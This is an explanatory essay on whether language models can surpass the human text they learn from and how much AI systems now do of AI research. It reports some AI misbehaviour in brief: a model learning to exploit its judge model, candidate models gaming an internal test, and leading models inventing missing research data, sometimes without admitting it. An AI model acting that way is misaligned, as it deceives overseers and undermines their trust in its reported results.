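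In 2017 Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques might work for protein folding. The laws of physics determine a protein's shape, much as the rules of Go determine who wins, but computing the shape from those laws is far too slow for a program to practise on millions of examples. AlphaFold instead learned from structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. A domain with fixed rules can therefore still require outside data if working out what the rules imply takes too much computation.

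Most human work is even less like Go. A new way of teaching children to read takes years to test, the children differ from one another, and their teachers and parents may still disagree about whether it worked.

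## Whether models trained on human text are held to a human level

New ideas in most fields, such as a new way of teaching children to read, can't be scored as quickly as a game of Go, so language models learn about those fields from what people have written. Some people conclude that such a model can never do better than the people who wrote its training text, a claim called the imitation ceiling.

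The argument that training on human text limits models to a human level is that pretraining, like training on another model's answers, doesn't favour true answers over false ones. If 70% of the people who post an answer to a certain riddle get it wrong, a model that could solve the riddle would still score best by giving the right answer a probability of only 30%. A more capable model may get better at predicting who will make the mistake without necessarily solving more riddles.

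### The cost of a second internet

Roger Dearnaley argues in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* that a huge model could portray an ordinary person better than any novelist or actor, but it would still be portraying an ordinary person. ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden, runaway rise in AI ability.) The model might also learn to write in one pass a scientific paper that would take a group of people months. He thinks this would be useful but would reach a limit, because nobody with an IQ of 1,000 has ever written anything for the model to learn from.

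Developers could ask the model to extrapolate beyond the people whose writing it was trained on. Dearnaley thinks part of this is easy, since a more intelligent person solves the same problems faster and with fewer mistakes. It is harder to guess which problems only such a person could solve, or what she would have learned from equally intelligent teachers. He guesses that a model could extrapolate from people with IQs of up to about 160 to an IQ of 180, or 240 at a generous estimate.

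Dearnaley thinks that to go further, the model would have to write its own training text at that higher level, about a whole internet's worth. Measurements of how language models improve with size suggest that a larger model needs proportionally more text. He assumes that imitating someone with an IQ of 240 takes a model 2.4 times as large as imitating someone with an IQ of 100. The larger model then needs 2.4 times as much text, and each word takes 2.4 times as much computation to produce, so the total computation is about 5.8 times what it would take to simulate the writing of the first internet, which people supplied almost free.

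In general, a *k*-fold improvement takes *k*² times as much computation. Even if each generation of AI also makes computers *k* times faster, each round takes *k* times as long as the one before. If ability doubled each time and the first round took a year, five rounds would take 31 years.

Dearnaley admits that he chose his assumption about computer speeds partly because it gave an interesting result. Using IQ as a quantity is also doubtful, because IQ scores only rank people against each other and don't imply that a score of 200 takes twice the computation of a score of 100. The larger weakness is his assumption that a model can surpass its training text only by producing a vast amount of better text. He qualified this in a later note, writing that quick and reliable feedback might take AI far beyond people in mathematics and perhaps in programming.

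### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky objects that predicting what a person will write can take more ability than the person has. Suppose a woman picks the primes 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model that reads left to right gets 8,633 first, so it must find the factors to predict the rest. If each prime had ten digits, the model's task would be far harder than hers.

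People also write down many things they could not have worked out, so their writing contains evidence about the world that they never noticed. Someone who posts a game between two chess programs could not have found most of the moves, and predicting them well requires playing about as well as the programs do. The results of a drug trial depend on what the drug does in the body, which the person typing them may not understand.

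These examples show that perfect prediction would require superhuman ability, but they don't show that training produces it. A model of limited size gains most from learning grammar, common facts and ordinary reasoning. Lists of prime factors make up a tiny part of its training text, so it can predict that text very well without learning to factorise large numbers. Yudkowsky is right that the task has no human-level ceiling, but how far training takes a model has to be found by experiment.

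A model that merely matched the best person in every field would be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived, because no person is at once a leading tax lawyer, virologist and translator of Persian poetry. It might also see connections between fields that no specialist could.

### Chess models that outplayed their examples

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested for this ceiling in chess, where the skill of people and models is easy to measure. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small language models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. None of them received the rules or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost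 a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as it predicts people would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. The researchers tried values from 0.001 to 1.5.

At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the chess model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,450, and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. A player rated 1,450 should score about 93% against one rated 1,000. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed 1,500.

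A model trained on human moves can outplay the people it learned from because always choosing its favourite move works like taking a vote among them. Suppose that in some position, beginners find the right move 40% of the time and play each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A faithful copy of these beginners also plays the right move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays its favourite gets it right every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a faithful copy of several players can never beat the best of them, while a model that always plays its favourite sometimes can.

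Stockfish's evaluations of the positions fit this explanation. For the model that learned from the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that Stockfish ranked best from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Avoiding a blunder at a critical moment can matter more than playing slightly better throughout the game.

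Voting fails when most of the voters make the same mistake, because the model will then make it every time. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves varied less, and they think this is why the third model could not beat its examples. The result suggests that voting helps less as the players improve, though three models are thin evidence for a trend. A rating of 1,500 is also far below a master's. The experiment shows that a model can surpass everyone it learned from by removing their scattered errors, but the researchers say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

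### Practice without human solutions

A model might get further if something other than human writing corrected it. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers started with a model that had only been pretrained and gave it no worked solutions to copy. They supplied roughly 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, with reference answers or tests that software could use to check the model's work.

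The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training procedure compared each answer with the others. If four right answers score 1 and 12 wrong ones score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an adjusted score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

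On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it rechecked its steps more often. Its developers had not shown it how to do so at this stage, but its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematical reasoning. A related model that first learned from a few thousand examples of more readable, human-style reasoning scored 59.0%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples, and further training raised the score for that line of models to 79.8%.

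This training also used far less text than Dearnaley's second internet. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, they would have totaled about 211 billion words or word fragments, which is 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion in the pretraining text. When its answers can be checked reliably, a model can learn a lot from a relatively small amount of its own work.

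DeepSeek could not do the same for writing, because no fixed rule can score an essay. It used a second model as the judge, but found that the model being trained could learn to exploit the judge. The developers therefore used this kind of judge only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

DeepSeek's developers still had to collect the questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. For example, a program that doubles the numbers in a list and adds them up turns 1, 2, 3 into 12. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it (a list containing only 6 would do), or write the program from several examples of its inputs and outputs.

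The same model receives a reward for setting good questions. If it solves its own question in a quarter of its attempts, the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it always or never solves the question, the reward is zero. The difficulty of the questions therefore rises with the model's ability, as it does for a program that plays Go against itself. Practice on programming questions also raised the model's average mathematics score from 23.9% to 39.1%.

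Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, went further and removed the outside check. They gave a small model a single instruction, such as to invent algebra problems. The model answered each problem four times, and they rewarded the most common answer. For programming, the model wrote its own tests.

| | Started from | Who set the problems | What judged the answers | Accuracy before and after |
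|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | People | Reference answers and tests | 15.6% to 77.9% (AIME 2024) |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | The model | A computer running the programs | 40.2% to 50.4% (programming and mathematics) |
| Self-questioning, algebra | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3 billion parameters | The model | Its own most common answer | 44.0% to 60.0% (linear equations) |
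| Self-questioning, programming | Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, 3 billion parameters | The model | Its own tests | 32.0% to 39.1% (Codeforces) |

Most of the 16-point gain in algebra may have come from better formatting, because accuracy on linear equations rose to 55.3% even when Chen and colleagues rewarded the model only for presenting its answers in the expected format. They also reported the best score at any point in training, which makes the method look better.

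A model rewarded for matching its own majority answer can also learn to make mistakes. In one published example, the solver had to work out 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. It rounded the quotient, 3.69, down to 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of its attempts had done the same, the procedure would have rewarded the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing inside the system can correct an error that its answers consistently share.

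R-Zero, another method from 2025, has one model set questions and another answer them, without an outside check. Its successors try to fix its weaknesses. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human examples to guide the questions. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) addresses the risk that a model's questions will become too narrow, a risk R-Zero tries to reduce by penalising repetition. *J-Zero* (2026) develops a judge alongside the models that set and answer the questions.

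### Where the gains level off

Zhao and colleagues' smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, seemed to stop improving on tasks like those it practised, while versions with 7 and 14 billion were still improving after 200 training steps. The three models' average scores on other tests rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, from smallest to largest. The two larger models started with almost the same score, 40.2% and 40.1%, so the largest apparently had more unused ability for practice to bring out. A version of Meta's Llama started at 16.0% and gained only 3.2 points. The gains from practice without human answers seem to depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

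The methods published in 2026 level off at different points. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching for information, and the model improved little or not at all after the early rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that work with images. One of them rose from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds and to 56.6% after five, without levelling off.

*RemoteZero* (2026) gives the best evidence about the cause of one plateau. Its model learns to answer questions about images of the Earth without human answers to learn from. Accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, by which time progress had nearly stopped. When the researchers doubled the collection of questions at each stage, progress resumed. The model had run out of useful practice on the same questions, and new ones from outside were enough to help it improve, even without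 answers.

More correction doesn't always help, because a model has to be able to use it. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the right answers to questions they had answered wrongly. Each model wrote itself a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then tried again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by 4.4% on average, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. The result may not apply to much larger models. The study also tested only whether a model could explain its own mistake, while reinforcement learning can improve a model by having it try many answers, even if it never understands why the wrong ones failed.

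"Zero" in these names can mislead because, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started with random parameters, all of these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. A language model with random parameters that chose among 50,000 word fragments would produce any particular answer ten fragments long about once in 10^47 tries. Practice could not improve it, because it would almost never get anything right. DeepSeek's starting model could already solve some competition problems, so training could reinforce its correct answers.

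These experiments are therefore evidence that models can exceed the level of the human text they learn from, but not that they can do without it. People also no longer write all of the text that models learn from. DeepSeek says that its starting model learned only from web pages and e-books, but that some of the web pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned from those models indirectly.

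### When models learn from one another's writing

As AI writes more of the web, developers may find it harder to train new models on purely human text. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which model output replaced human writing altogether. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first. After several rounds, a model given a passage about medieval church architecture continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

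Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that nobody has to throw the human text away. In their experiments with children's stories, images of faces and the shapes of molecules, errors stayed roughly level when each new model learned from the original data plus everything earlier models had produced. Errors grew when the researchers replaced the data each time.

Suppose a researcher measures 100 women in a town where women's heights typically differ from the average by 7 cm. Her estimate of the average will typically be off by about 0.7 cm. A computer then generates 100 heights that vary in the same way around her estimate, and she makes a new estimate from those alone. This adds a new error to the old one. If she keeps repeating this, the squared errors add up, so after 100 rounds the typical error is ten times as large, or 7 cm.

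If she instead keeps the real measurements and every invented set, the 100 women invented in the second round are only half of her data, those in the third round only a third, and so on. The squared error is then

0.7² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …),

and the sum in brackets never reaches 1.65. The typical error therefore stays below 0.9 cm, however many rounds she runs. But it never gets back below 0.7 cm either. Keeping the real data prevents collapse, but the invented women tell her nothing new about the town.

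Later in 2024, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion from a simplified mathematical model. They found that if as little as 1% of the training data comes from an AI model, enlarging the whole dataset can stop improving the result. Their finding applies to mixtures of good and bad data in which nobody knows which is which, so it doesn't show that carefully chosen model output is useless.

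Improvement depends on choosing which outputs to learn from, as in reinforcement learning with reliable checks. If someone had used a tape measure to correct the computer's unrealistic heights, its later estimates could have improved. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI can improve by training on its own unchecked writing, but it doesn't apply in the same way when a proof checker or a computer has tested the model's answers.

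### Discoveries that nobody has written down

Researchers could test whether human text limits a model to a human level by training it only on text written before a discovery, then asking it to make that discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed using a 1911 cutoff to see whether a model could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

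Such a test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than the trillions of words in a modern training set, so a model might fail because it had too little to read. Later knowledge could also slip in, for example through a 1960 introduction to an 1890 physics textbook. The questions themselves could give away the idea. Asking whether matter might curve space and time would give the model most of what Einstein had to think of, so it would be fairer to ask why Mercury's orbit doesn't quite fit Newton's theory, a mismatch astronomers already knew about.

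People would also have to avoid using hindsight to choose the answer. If a model proposed 1,000 theories of gravity and a physicist picked out the one that matched Einstein's, the result would depend largely on her knowledge. In a fair test, the model would have to choose the best one itself or propose an observation that could decide between the theories. A success would show that the model could combine what people had written into a theory that none of them had written. Einstein also relied on earlier work, including geometry that Bernhard Riemann developed in the 1850s.

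Open problems offer a version of this test in which the answer can't leak, provided nobody has solved them without the organisers knowing. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, pointed out that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but it didn't go beyond what people had written.

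A much larger test began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warns in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the others could contain errors. The Next Web reported that the collection includes a claimed proof of one class of cases of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

A Lean proof leaves little doubt that the reasoning is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had proved it before. Mathematicians have had very little time to do this for the whole collection. Even a correct and original theorem may be one that a good mathematician could have proved in an afternoon if she had thought of trying, so the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how far the model surpasses people.

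If even a few of the more difficult results hold up, the strongest form of the imitation ceiling is false, because a model that learned from human writing will have proved things no human had proved. That would still fit Dearnaley's later note, which suggests that AI could far surpass people in mathematics long before it does so in sciences where checking takes years. A chemist who proposes a new drug has no equivalent of Lean, so she has to make the compound and test it on patients, and some harmful effects may take a decade to appear.

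## What AI systems still take from people when they do AI research

Results in AI research are harder to check than mathematical proofs but easier to check than the effects of a drug. A researcher who changes how a model learns can train it and measure the difference, often within days. But she has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for determining whether the gain will hold in a much larger model, or whether another project would have been a better use of the week.

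Suppose a team wants its next model to handle long documents more reliably. The work includes choosing this problem over others, thinking of possible solutions, writing the code, running the experiments and deciding whether any improvement is real. In late 2026, AI systems need people much less for some of these steps than for others. Many of the figures on this come from laboratories reporting on their own models, and outsiders can check few of them.

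### Writing code and running experiments

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. Each engineer was merging about eight times as much code as before, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the constraint.

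Suppose one engineer takes six hours to write a change and a second engineer takes two hours to review it. If Claude writes the change in a few minutes, people spend two hours on it instead of eight, so the work can go about four times as fast. If Claude then writes eight times as many changes, the reviewer needs 16 hours to read them instead of two.

AI systems have also become good at rerunning other people's experiments. A test called CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. But the published paper already contains the question, method and answer.

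AI can search for new solutions when a computer can score the results. AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, writes many versions of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It found faster ways to do the matrix multiplication that neural networks rely on, and better schedules for Google's data centres. Chen, Wang and Qu call AlphaEvolve the clearest example of AI's output feeding back into AI development. People chose the problems and supplied the scorers.

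Longer and less well-defined tasks still tend to need human help. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. A person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI measured this progress itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI now aims to build a more independent AI researcher by March 2028.

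### Deciding whether a result is real

A finished paper can look better than the research behind it. Chen, Wang and Qu describe ResearchArena, a test in which coding agents based on Claude, Codex and Kimi carried out whole research projects. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Those scores turned out to be too high when reviews also covered the material behind the papers, and when people did a further check.

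In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, the people best placed to judge, rejected both results. This is only two cases, and researchers who have spent months on a question may judge a rival answer harshly. Still, the agents evidently failed at something other than programming.

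In another test that Chen, Wang and Qu report, seven leading models were given tasks that could not succeed, and the only honest response was to say so. They failed to do this 34.2% of the time. When data were missing, all seven made some up, and they differed only in whether they admitted it. Removing the pressure to finish made them more open about the invented data, but they still invented it. A person who checks the files may quickly notice invented data that the paper alone might never reveal.

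People may not be able to check AI systems' research indefinitely. Yang and colleagues warn that human feedback may stop being informative once models match the people who give it. But a reviewer doesn't always need to be smarter than the author to discover that the measurements in a table were never taken.

### How closed the loops are

Chen, Wang and Qu sort their 1,250 papers partly by who checks each improvement. Sometimes a person reviews every change. More often an automatic signal, such as a set of software tests, selects the changes and people audit the outcome. They call it a closed loop when the system makes, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Such a loop can still receive data and test results from outside, so it is not necessarily a closed system.

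Nearly all the papers in the survey describe loops that people audit. The survey is limited evidence because one person classified the papers and 74% of them appeared in 2026, too recently for anyone to know which will last. Laboratories with the most advanced systems publish only part of what they do, so their loops may be more closed than the ones surveyed.

A-Evolve-Training is the most fully automated research loop that Chen, Wang and Qu found. In it, an AI system ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters. Over several weeks and four rounds, the system proposed changes to the data and the method, launched the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no human involvement. Its model finished eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry.

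Partway through, candidate models began setting records on the system's own test without improving on the external one. The system detected this mismatch and began treating high scores on its own test as possibly misleading. It could do this only because it had an external score for comparison. People had also set the objective and decided what kinds of changes the system could try.

Other systems do without human experts but still take a good deal from people. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that teaches itself to work in an unfamiliar field. A language model reads the field's documents, writes notes and instructions for itself, attempts some tasks and revises the instructions when it fails. It keeps a revision only if it fixes failures without spoiling tasks the model could already do. One model met every requirement on 55% of new tasks that required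 firm-specific knowledge, up from 30%, and another rose from 35% to 46%.

Zhu and colleagues call this recursive because the model also keeps notes on how its learning went and uses them in later rounds. But the documents, training tasks and feedback all came from outside, and the model's parameters never changed. A trainee at a law firm gets similar help from the firm's files, old cases and a supervisor's comments.

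### Choosing what to try

Anthropic has tested whether its own models choose the next step in a research session better than its own researchers did. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. The sessions already had a purpose, so the test did not measure whether a model can decide which problem to work on.

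Models are less reliable when they judge whole proposals. Chen, Wang and Qu cite SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions and paired with human reviewers' soundness scores. All 12 models in the study were too optimistic about the proposals' soundness. A laboratory that let such a model choose its projects would waste much of its computing time on bad ones.

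Scientists seem to keep the early stages of research for themselves. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions in August and September 2026. The sessions include conversations with Claude and work in Claude Code, its programming tool, and they span all the sciences, not just AI.

| | Share of researchers' working time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
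|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communicating | 16% | 32% | not given |
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because a session is not an hour of work. They also record what people ask Claude to do, which may differ from what it can do. A biologist might hand over her statistics because she finds them tedious, and keep the hypotheses because they are why she became a biologist.

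Choosing a question includes noticing when it is no longer worth pursuing. Chen, Wang and Qu know of no test for that ability. They mention one study in which agents received records of earlier failed attempts. The records sped up progress, but could also keep a capable agent from trying approaches that weren't in them. We have less evidence about this ability in AI than about any other part of research taste, because nobody has found a good way to score it.

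### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude does this work with only high-level supervision (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget). Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models to rate the work, so Claude's errors about its own contribution could affect the result.

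AI could do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If Claude instantly did the tasks that take up 26% of working time, and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The gain could be larger if AI also helped people with the other 74%.

Forecasts of Claude's share of Anthropic's research depend on the curve used to extend the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August does reach 100% in about November 2027. But an exponential curve through the same two points passes 100% in October 2026, which did not happen. The share could also level off if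 Claude took over the easiest work first.

### How much faster the work goes

Between August and October 2026, METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic with unusual access to the company. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on the computing power used for training, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

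The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. The higher figure relies partly on three models that Anthropic had not released.

| | Speed compared with before | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 | METR, using Anthropic's data |
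| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, using Anthropic's data |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | METR |
| Other laboratories' models included | 1.4 | METR |
| Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 | Anthropic |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 | Anthropic's staff |

The 12 in the last row could be consistent with a laboratory that goes twice as fast. If AI made people 12 times faster at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, the work would take 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5 of the original time. But the 12 may also be wrong. It came from informal polls on the company's Slack, which METR treated as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the framing of its questions,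 and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the doubling, and thinks AI mattered less in late 2025 than it does now. Staff said AI was helping mainly as an assistant, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. So the doubling mostly reflects people working with AI, and is weak evidence of how fast AI would progress without them. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest.

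METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. His worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with little evidence about which human contributions still matter.

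Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

Suppose a laboratory's AI doubles in ability, and this doubles the amount of research the laboratory can do. If the next doubling needs 50% more research than the last, it will take three quarters as long. A doubling that took 12 months would be followed by one of 9 months, then 6.75, and on paper infinitely many would fit into 48 months. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the one before, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though AI does more of the work every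 year. The boundary between speeding up and slowing down, where each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, is a threshold like Turing's.

METR's estimate doesn't show which side of this threshold Anthropic is on. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled once, and it could double again or stay where it is. Training compute kept growing during this period, though no faster than before. To be self-sustaining in Chan and colleagues' sense, the acceleration would have to continue without any growth in outside inputs.

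The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the present process "lossy self-improvement". He accepts that models help people build better models, but thinks friction uses up much of each gain before it can contribute to the next. Code review at Anthropic is one example. It would matter less if models could review code as reliably as people do, but another step would probably then become the slowest.

AI systems that do AI research probably still depend on people for computing power. If every experiment occupies 1,000 chips for a week and a laboratory has 10,000 chips, it can run only ten experiments a week, even if its AI thinks of 20 million ideas. A more intelligent AI would still help if it chose better experiments or found a way to learn the same thing with 100 chips. How much computing power limits the research therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

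Chen, Wang and Qu report that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether researchers' labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model it can, so an AI that supplied unlimited labour might keep speeding up progress with the chips it had. In another model, which accounted for the growing size of the largest training runs, progress required both, so a shortage of chips would hold it back. The same data therefore support opposite forecasts, depending on what counts as an experiment.

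METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

Chen, Wang and Qu base their sceptical case on a possible shortage of computing power, model collapse, and the weakness of current systems at choosing problems. But they add that none of this limits how far AI can progress while people provide the direction. They think such human-directed progress may be what the leading laboratories are already pursuing.

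### Chips, power and robots

Every AI system needs chips and electricity from outside, but these don't supply ideas for improving it. People currently build the power stations and run the chip factories, so AI depends on their labour, and a supplier could slow a laboratory down by refusing to sell it chips. This dependence would end if machines could do the same physical work, even if nobody ever taught them anything new about AI.

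Machines are still a long way from improving themselves, and robots face obstacles that software doesn't. Software can test thousands of versions of itself at once and delete the bad ones. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that each trial takes up a robot's time and wears out its parts, and that somebody may have to put everything back in place afterwards. Restoring a robot's old software also doesn't repair anything it broke during a trial.

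A robot arm that keeps failing to pick up a bottle may need a new movement, or it may be mistaking a light touch for a firm hold, in which case practising the movement won't help. If its sensor also records a slipping bottle as a success, the robot will learn to repeat the mistake. An expert could correct it, but so could a better sensor. In 2016, researchers trained a robot to grasp using the outcomes of tens of thousands of its own attempts.

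Luo and colleagues reviewed studies of physical robots, most of them about handling objects. The robots got better at tasks and sometimes at learning, but no study has yet isolated a gain that came from a robot improving the way it improves itself. More practice without people also tends to bring modest gains that level off, and sometimes performance gets worse. A robot may keep collecting examples of the grasps it already does well, or a repair may stop working when the robot gets a new gripper.
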